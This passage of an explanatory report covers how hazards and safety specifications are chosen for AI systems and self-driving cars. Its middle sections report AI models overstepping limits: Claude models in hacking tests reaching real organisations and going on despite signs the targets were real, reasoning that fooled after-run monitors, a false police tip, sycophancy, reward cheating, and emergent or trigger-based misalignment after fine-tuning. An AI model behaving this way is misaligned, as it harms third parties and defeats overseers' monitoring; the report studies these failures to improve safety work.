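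Mylius proposes STPA, the analysis of commands and feedback that engineers already use for aircraft and chemical plants. For AI, the controllers include people, teams and software as well as the model. The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back.
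3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur.

Suppose a company can withdraw a model from public use. In the third step, analysts would ask what happens if it fails to withdraw a dangerous model, withdraws one that a hospital relies on, acts too late, or restores the model too soon. In the fourth, they would look for reasons the company might make these mistakes, such as a missing alarm or a manager who doesn't want to lose customers.

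Mylius's trial identified organisational causes as well as technical ones. One was that security staff might lack the authority to enforce a shutdown if research managers resisted, which is close to what happened to TEPCO's civil engineers. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem, because it lies in the company.

The main objection is the amount of work involved. Analysts need a detailed diagram of the whole system, even if they study only one kind of loss, and AI companies work quickly and employ few people who know the method. Mylius replies that a company can begin with a small trial. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to study the reliability of the company's services. They found defects that had contributed to at least four major incidents, which would probably have been prevented if the defects had been found earlier. He suggests that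 an AI company assign one or two people, who could learn the method in a few weeks if they already worked in system safety.

His trial does not show that STPA finds more AI hazards than a good workshop would. He had no second team studying the same system in the usual way, and he did not work with a developer's confidential information. He accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The company trial he recommends would be a better test, because the analysts would compare their results with the company's existing list and record how long they took.

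STPA also starts with people choosing which losses to prevent. In Mylius's example, all six are losses to the AI company, including lost productivity, damage to its reputation and legal trouble. He notes that a full analysis could include losses to others, such as harm to national security. If the analysts leave those out in the first step, they will not be added in the remaining three steps.

Mylius also wants developers to state in their frameworks which method they use. In their 2026 frameworks, OpenAI refers to "structured processes" and Google DeepMind refers to its risk taxonomies, but neither names a method that an outsider could check. Anthropic promises to publish its criteria for choosing dangers, which would at least give a reviewer something specific to dispute.

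### Expert choice and wider participation

Experts have a strong claim to choose what AI systems are checked for when the danger depends on specialised knowledge. A member of the public is unlikely to know which step in making a biological weapon is hardest, or whether a model makes it easier. Some of the knowledge is also secret. OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Testing also takes time, so if developers had to test for every danger anyone proposed, they might examine the worst ones less carefully.

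These are good arguments for letting experts decide how a harm could happen and how to test for it, but weaker arguments for letting them decide which harms matter. A biologist can estimate how many people a pathogen might kill, but can't use biology to settle whether a catastrophe begins at 50 deaths or at several thousand, or whether a manipulated election belongs on the same list as a cyberattack. Those are value judgments, and the people who would suffer the harm have at least as good a claim as experts to make them.

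The companies' experts also have a conflict of interest, because each danger on the list costs money to test for and may delay a product. The experts may still act in good faith, and a company also has reasons to avoid a disaster. But the conflict is a reason for someone else to review what the experts leave out, as the history of AECL and Boeing suggests.

Wider participation also has weaknesses. People asked to name dangers will tend to name those they have heard of, so a public panel may overlook an obscure but serious one. A company can also consult the public and then ignore the answers. In Collective Constitutional AI, nothing obliged Anthropic to use any of the public's principles.

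STPA's first two steps suggest a way to divide the work. Users, workers, patients and others could say which losses they find unacceptable, and specialists could then work out how an AI system might cause those losses. The groups could write their lists separately, before seeing the developers' list, so that any agreement between the lists would mean more. Specialists could still add losses that the public had missed.

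Under OpenAI's governance framework and Anthropic's policy, only people inside the company can formally propose a change. A teacher who thinks the checks omit a danger to children can write to either company, but neither document requires a reply.

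## Which AI failures lay outside the checks?

AI systems have harmed people, or come close to it, in ways their developers had not checked for. The cases here involve language models and self-driving cars. Much of the evidence about the language models comes from their developers' own reports, so it is detailed but not neutral.

### A flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check made before the release. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff chatted with the model. Safety tests mainly covered help that a malicious user could obtain and bad answers about suicide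 and health. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it.

OpenAI's written rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the company had already chosen the property, but it had no test for sycophancy before release. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The trial with users also counted thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to favour the same agreeable answers that training had encouraged, and its good result was therefore weak evidence. De Millo and colleagues raised the same problem with programs and specifications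 that are not derived independently.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days by watching how people used the update, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that bad behaviour could block a release even if nobody could measure it precisely. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and concludes that the company released the update too early. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

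OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on how many people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Six months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for future models. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

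The August 2025 version of GPT-5, which was already in use, did badly on OpenAI's new tests. It scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health, where 1 would mean no disallowed answers. The October version scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI picked difficult conversations for these tests, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

The improvement also calls for some caution, because OpenAI used the same detailed definitions of good and bad answers to train the model and to track its performance. A high score therefore shows that the model learned those definitions. The right definitions are a matter of judgment, and the clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

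### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a model for a particular job, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and Owain Evans, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and their colleagues found that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside that job, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) explains that researchers found one such failure by accident. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the examples never mentioned. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. But when they asked it to rate its own alignment with human values, it answered 40 out of 100, which made them curious.

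The model refused when the researchers asked for a napalm recipe, but it gave malicious answers to some harmless questions. When asked what to do about an annoying husband, it suggested poisoning him, and when asked for its philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. A tester could have passed this model after checking only that it refused harmful requests, or only that it did the job it had been fine-tuned for.

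The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes models that researchers trained to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger. The models gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and behaved normally when it wasn't, so a tester who asked the right questions but didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because people checking the training data are less likely to notice subtle errors.

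Later work suggests that training data need not be harmful to produce misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) reports such answers from models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. The misalignment rate was 5.88% for a dataset about aesthetic taste and 4.52% for one about toilet humour and the like, similar to the rates other researchers had found with deliberately insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 27 to 35% of the time. The studies used different models, questions and definitions of misalignment, so the difference in rates is weak evidence of which data is worse.

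Wang and colleagues also looked for a check that didn't depend on asking the right question. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training, and found a pattern that grew stronger in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, the pattern is most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Sometimes the pattern revealed a problem before the test questions did.

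OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes using such patterns as an early warning during training. It also reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to reverse the effect in one model. The proposed check is broader than a list of questions, because the same pattern appears after many kinds of bad training. But the researchers found it by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and a different kind of misalignment might produce a different pattern. In their experiments, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more prone to deception and to sabotaging oversight.

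### Tests that reached real systems

To measure how well a model can hack, testers ask it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional computer network. Anthropic ran such tests without the safeguards it adds to released models, to see what the models could do unhindered. Such tests are safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests came from an outside company, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. Neither company knew, and the two affected organisations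 that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

The test environment was described in the instructions as isolated, but nobody had confirmed that it was. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on this single layer of protection, and that its work on monitoring had overlooked tests run by outsiders. It now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model which systems it may touch, and watch each run as it happens.

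Those measures deal with the environment, but the checks had not covered the models' behaviour either. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. It revised this view in September after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. In the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, clearer signs that the targets were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

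The September assessment also reported a fourth incident, which the first review had missed, and admitted that testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now built such a simulation, in which Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

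Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning repeatedly included the false claim that the environment was simulated, and the monitors accepted it. Other monitors, which block actions during a run, did catch the incident.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, confirms that isolation was only part of the problem. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, their standard practice at the time, so a check that the environment was set up as intended would have passed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access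 by default.

In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. One case did not involve a hacking test. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The exercise's designers had not ruled out pages where filling in a form has consequences. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

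### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have to decide which people and situations the software should expect. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each switch discarded her earlier positions, so the software failed to predict that she would keep moving into the car's path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but waited another second to respond because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking.

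Uber expected the person in the driver's seat to handle whatever the software could not, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave this as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to allow for people crossing anywhere. When Uber replayed the crash data, the new version braked about four seconds before impact.

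A safety precaution caused part of the harm in a Cruise robotaxi accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after many kinds of collision because a car stopped in traffic is a danger. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that someone was under the car.

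California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had not at first shown it video of the dragging. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

American drivers learn to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, but some of Waymo's robotaxis failed to do so. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded 19 violations by late November, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December, and the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

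On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo had prepared for broken lights. Its cars were supposed to treat them as four-way stops, sometimes after asking a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working lights that day, but that so many requested confirmation at once that the replies came late.

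A test with one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this, because the fault appears only when many cars need help at once. As an invented example, suppose the remote workers can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars send 80. The queue grows by 20 cars every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, even though every car and worker is following the rules. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could act more decisively, and would revise the confirmation procedure, which dated from when its fleet was smaller.

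### Planning for unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022, covers accidents in which nothing breaks. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm caused by a design that is inadequate for a situation or by foreseeable misuse. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

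| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The car copes, and tests confirm it | The car would cope, but nobody has checked |
| Hazardous | Engineers change the design and test it again | Engineers search for these and estimate how much risk remains |

Engineers can write a test for each known hazardous scenario and repeat it after each change. They look for unknown ones by driving long distances, simulating random combinations of traffic and weather, and analysing what might confuse the sensors. The standard requires them to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, but not to show that no unknown hazard exists. Someone therefore has to decide what "acceptable" means.

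Driving alone is a slow way to find rare hazards. If a hazardous event happens on average once in M miles, the chance of driving m miles without meeting it is about

e^(−m/M)

A fleet must drive about 3 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering an event that happens once every million miles on average. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have the same chance of encountering one. After 5 million miles, the chance would be only 5 to 39%.

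By the same calculation, if a fleet drives 30 million miles without any serious accident, engineers can be about 95% confident that serious accidents of all kinds together happen less than once in 10 million miles, even if they haven't listed the kinds. But the figure applies only to the software and conditions of those miles, so it doesn't cover a city-wide power cut if the fleet has never driven through one.

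ISO 21448 therefore also expects developers to keep monitoring cars in use. When something goes wrong, engineers work out what triggered it, add that scenario to the known hazards, change the design and keep the new test for later versions. Deciding how broadly to describe the scenario is difficult. "A bus stopped at this driveway in Atlanta" is too narrow, and "any stopped vehicle" might leave cars waiting behind every delivery van. A hazard can also remain dangerous after engineers have identified it, as in Austin, where the violations continued after Waymo's first update.

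Monitoring also needs someone to recognise the harm and report it. In Austin, cameras on buses supplied the evidence. Anthropic had the records of the hacking tests all along but examined most of them only after another company's disclosure. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

### Warnings that people overruled

In several of these cases, someone had doubts before the failure. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good results from its automated tests and user trial over this vague impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

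Five days before the crash in Tempe, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving programme, emailed executives that the test cars were too often involved in accidents that caused damage. The Information, a technology news site, published his warning in December 2018. He wanted Uber to put two people in each car again instead of one. He did not predict that the software would mishandle a jaywalking pedestrian, but a second person watching the road might still have prevented the death, because a general precaution can cover hazards that nobody has listed.

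Austin's school district gave the most specific warning. It asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while buses were picking up and dropping off children, until the problem was fixed. Waymo declined and continued to rely on software updates. Anthropic staff had recorded milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic also says that reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms. It suspects that such exercises, which reward a model for cheating, contributed to the incidents.

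The four kinds of omission found in older accidents recur in these AI failures. Uber's design left out jaywalkers, and Anthropic relied on isolation that nobody had verified. OpenAI's sycophancy failure and Waymo's school bus failure fit less neatly, because both companies had the right rule. OpenAI had no test for its rule, and Waymo's tests had not shown that its cars would break the rule for school buses.

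Hindsight makes all these warnings look stronger than they were. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they feel uneasy before every release, their unease is no reason to cancel one. Even then, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong, written a test from them and run it on the old and new versions before deciding whether to release the update.

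## How do proposals for provably safe AI choose what to prove?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They want developers of safety-critical AI to supply a quantitative guarantee as well as tests, such as a proof that the system obeys its safety rules or a reliable upper limit on the chance that it breaks them. Such a guarantee depends on which rules people write.

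### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks that the system meets the specification in that world model. In the junction example, these correspond to the environment model, the chosen properties and the tool that searches for two green lights.

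The new element is that the answer can be a number. Let π be the system's rule for choosing actions and m the world model. The specification ψ assigns the pair a value between 0 and 1:

0 ≤ ψ(π, m) ≤ 1

The verifier calculates or estimates this value, and the system passes if it falls in a permitted range. For example, ψ might be the probability that the system seriously injures someone within a year, and the permitted range might be anything below one in a million. People have to choose both the event and the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues write that these choices should reflect society's criteria for risk, and that people should ideally settle them by "collective deliberation". Their definition doesn't specify who would take part.

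### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column below adds what people would have to decide.

| Level | Specification | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | A group of people judge the system by intuition | Who the judges are, and what happens when they disagree |
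| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an AI model interprets | The wording, and whether to trust the interpretation |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are easy to state | Which properties to include |
| 4 | Formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | The rules, and the examples that teach each concept |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | Whether each part is right, and whether any part is missing |
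| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Every kind of harm that matters, and how to state it |
| 7 | A complete description of everything people might want, in every context | Everything, including whose wishes count when they conflict |

Most of the verified software described earlier, such as DeepMind's test program for Signal, is at roughly level 3. At level 4, the junction's rule might be "no road turns green while a person is on it", and a neural network would decide which camera images contain a person. If its training images include few people in wheelchairs, the network may fail to recognise them, and a proof that assumes its answers are correct will still succeed. At level 7, the coverage claim would be true by definition, but somebody would still have to judge whether the description was complete, so the regress would remain.

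Engineers routinely write specifications for medical devices and for robots that must avoid collisions, but writing one for a general-purpose chatbot is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs.

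### A DNA synthesiser and its list

One way to avoid this difficulty is to prove narrow properties. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building complex systems out of simple parts whose properties have been proved. Both also contributed to Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, which gives examples of the approach: a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, an AI chip that works only in certain places, and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

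A DNA synthesiser assembles DNA to order. Let B be a list of forbidden sequences. The property is then

every sequence the machine makes is outside B

Engineers can state this without modelling the human body, because the machine only has to compare each order with the list. Biologists have to write the list, and the coverage claim requires it to include every harmful sequence. DNA has four letters, so there are 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible sequences of 200 letters. Nobody could assess them all, and the machine would make any pathogen missing from the list.

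Omohundro has since described a stricter version, in which the machine makes only the sequences on an approved list, A. He suggests that a biosafety board could write it. The coverage claim becomes

A ∩ H = ∅

where H is now the set of harmful sequences. This is a much easier claim to examine, because the board can go through A one entry at a time. The machine would also refuse a pathogen that nobody has ever thought of, simply because nobody had approved it.

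Under the approved list, a laboratory that designs a new vaccine would have to wait for the board to approve it. The board would have to decide how much evidence of safety to demand, and whether a customer could join several approved fragments into something dangerous. A proof about each order separately would not rule out dangerous combinations.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a far more ambitious version, in which an AI system rejects any sequence that could be used to produce something harmful to human health and accepts those that could benefit health. This replaces the list with a model of how molecules cause disease. Somebody also has to make a value judgment, because the same sequence may be useful for making both a vaccine and a weapon.

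### What a definition of harm has to settle

The other strategy is to define harm in general, so that nobody needs a separate list for each machine. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition based on causal models, which describe how changing one event would change others. Each outcome o has a score u(o) between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default score d, which represents what people can normally expect. An event x causes harm if

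u(o) < d, and some alternative x′ would have led to an outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o)

In words, the outcome was worse than normal, and a different event would have led to a better one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver's five-minute wait at a red light scores 0.90 and a one-minute wait would have scored 0.95. If one-minute waits are normal in the city, d is 0.95 and the red light caused harm. If ten-minute waits are normal, d might be 0.85, and the same red light caused no harm. The dispute between drivers and the city about long red lights is therefore about what value d should have.

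In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann gives another possible baseline: what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This baseline is easier to agree on, but it can excuse neglect. A medical system that fails to report a tumour leaves the patient no worse off than if it had done nothing, even though the patient may have relied on it.

People also have to decide whose outcomes count. Dalrymple and colleagues combine all the consequences into one score, which is mathematically harmless, but someone has to decide how a short delay for a hundred drivers compares with a small risk to one pedestrian. The choice of alternatives matters too, because if the model contains only longer and shorter red lights, the definition cannot attribute an injury to the lack of a footbridge. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit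 that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

A developer could use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as the number of injuries people report. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute which tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. For example, it might be easier for a capable system to discourage reports than to prevent injuries. This makes omissions more dangerous in AI than at the junction, where the controller endangered the slow walker by accident. A system that plans ahead may seek out a harmful action that its rules allow, if the action helps it finish its task. As a partial remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further.

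Specifying the whole system instead of its parts sometimes helps. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian in an image, but engineers can define a collision. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that gives some rules priority over others, plus a smaller set of core rules that the car must obey even in situations its designers did not foresee. Someone then has to choose the priorities, such as whether the car may cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist.

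### Critics and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, criticised these proposals in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He says he likes formal verification but thinks some of its advocates overclaim. Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues at greater length against expecting strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Much of their criticism concerns whether anyone can model the world accurately enough, but several of their points are also about what to prove.

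Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson both object to the DNA example. Hatfield-Dodds says a synthesiser could not verify that DNA is safe for humans without "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson adds that a sequence can cause harm in several ways, for instance as the genome of a new virus or as an insertion into a person's own cells. To predict all the effects, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

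Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed a machine that works out which DNA is safe. They assumed a board would decide and the machine would only enforce its decision. Another reader complained that Dickson had attacked an impossible version of the idea and ignored the narrower one. These replies answer Dickson's objection for a machine that enforces a given list, but not for the more ambitious version in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. They also leave the biological judgment to the board, outside the proof.

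Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the framework leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit". A developer still has to convince others that the world model is accurate. He would prefer developers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Most approaches also need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty of writing one is not unique to theirs. Once a specification is written down, regulators and the public can challenge it.

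The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a developer would need threat modelling to write the specification. They disagree about how to divide effort between threat modelling and proof. Waymo had the right rule for school buses but its cars broke it, and a proof could in principle prevent that kind of failure. Uber's design left out jaywalkers, and a proof based on the same design would have left them out too. If most serious failures are like Uber's, Hatfield-Dodds is right about how to divide the effort.

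Dickson also argues that some dangers cannot be defined. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a rule against false statements would not prevent misinformation. Omohundro's general answer is that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified. He would place a gatekeeper between the AI and the world to let through only outputs that come with a valid proof that they meet the specification. This suits a DNA synthesiser, where the dangerous action takes one definite form. A gatekeeper for a chatbot would need a formal test for whether a text misleads, and Dickson doubts that anyone can easily write one.

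Dickson also thinks that narrow proofs leave most of the danger in place. Engineers verified that the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, would not fail because of its own bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it. Omohundro claims that a complex system without a proof is very likely to have flaws, and that powerful AI will find and exploit them. Both claims can be true, since a proof may be necessary for safety without being enough.

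Finally, Dickson expected AI to help much more with finding proofs than with modelling and specification. So far he seems right about that difference, though he underestimated how useful faster proofs would be. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people therefore have to audit carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would also suggest and criticise specifications.

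### Plural, probabilistic, conservative and revised specifications

Advocates of the framework suggest several ways to work with imperfect specifications, rather than assuming that people will write a single perfect one. Each addresses a different part of the objection.

A developer can use several specifications at once, which helps when people disagree about what counts as harm. The system might have to satisfy all of them, or the developer might weight each by how likely it is to be right. If three definitions of harm have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, an action that only the last one forbids counts as having a 10% chance of being harmful, so the system can treat it with caution. Neither method protects against harms that all the specifications omit. With weights, an action that none of the definitions forbids counts as having no chance of being harmful, however bad it is.

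Probabilities answer the complaint that nobody can model the world exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps in the model, the chance that it does so in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and n at 1,000, this is about 90%. Dickson objects that an estimate is much less interesting than a guarantee, particularly when the event is the release of a pathogen. A more important limit for the choice of properties is that the 90% is the chance of meeting the specification, so it doesn't account for harms the specification leaves out.

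Conservative specifications address omissions by forbidding more than necessary, which rules out many harms nobody has listed. The approved list of DNA sequences works this way. A more extreme example is a requirement that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world at all. A system that met this requirement would be less useful, since it could hardly run a traffic junction. It might also cause harm by not acting, for instance by ignoring an ambulance.

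People can also revise a specification as they learn. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a system in use for signs that its world model is wrong, and switching to a simpler backup if any appear. A developer could approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing approval. In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof, which the agency says supports continuous monitoring and updating as a security model for AI (NIST, 2026). The proof extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

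Revision deals with omissions that somebody discovers, usually after a harm or a near miss. Automatic monitoring will miss some of them because it compares the world with the model's predictions, not with what people want. Suppose the junction's model correctly predicts that slow walkers will still be on the road when the light changes, but no rule mentions them. The monitor will detect no discrepancy, so a person has to notice that the predicted outcome is unacceptable.

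### Safeguarded AI turns to cybersecurity

The British government's research agency ARIA has put these ideas into practice in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led until Nora Ammann took over. When the programme began in 2024, its aim was to show that AI could manage systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

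The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He expected ordinary models to be able to use the programme's tools soon, so he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop AI that could. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools themselves. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

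These changes move the programme towards properties that are easier to state, but ARIA attributes them to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so they do not show that the critics were right about specification. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a 2026 call for some teams to build and verify security-critical components and for others to attack verified systems. The attackers could be especially useful for finding omissions, because they can look for weaknesses that the builders' properties do not cover.

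One of the funded projects, Keystone, shows how narrow such properties can be. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the team is building software that runs language models for many customers at once. It is concerned about attacks that shut the service down and failures that leak one customer's data to another on the same chip. A proof that these cannot happen would be valuable to hospitals and governments that rely on such services, but it would not restrict what the model tells them.

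Security specialists also seem to favour specific properties. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank ways of making AI more secure. Formal verification came ninth in importance, behind measures such as sharing information about incidents and limiting what AI agents have permission to do. Its entry in the paper describes mechanisms that provably prevent "specific dangerous or unaligned AI actions", such as moving data out without authorisation. The paper discloses that one of its contributors co-founded a company that could benefit from this recommendation.

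Safeguarded AI still funds research on the wider question of who should choose. Ammann wants tools that help people express their goals and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions in a draft specification. She also wants methods that let the people a system affects deliberate about acceptable risk, and bargaining formulas for combining their preferences when they disagree. One of the programme's teams studies the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. The interviewees know where deliveries fail, but patients who have gone without a drug might name losses that the industry does not track.

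## Can AI models choose the properties?

Ammann hopes that AI tools will reveal hidden assumptions, which would help with only part of choosing a property. At the junction, somebody has to notice that slow walkers could be hurt, decide that this harm is worth preventing, and write the requirement in a form a verifier can check. AI models can attempt all three tasks, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Researchers have tested models most thoroughly on writing requirements, because a program can score much of that work automatically.

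### Writing down a property that a person has chosen

Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list, and an AI model writes the specification "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give this example in *claimcheck*, which describes a tool for catching such omissions.

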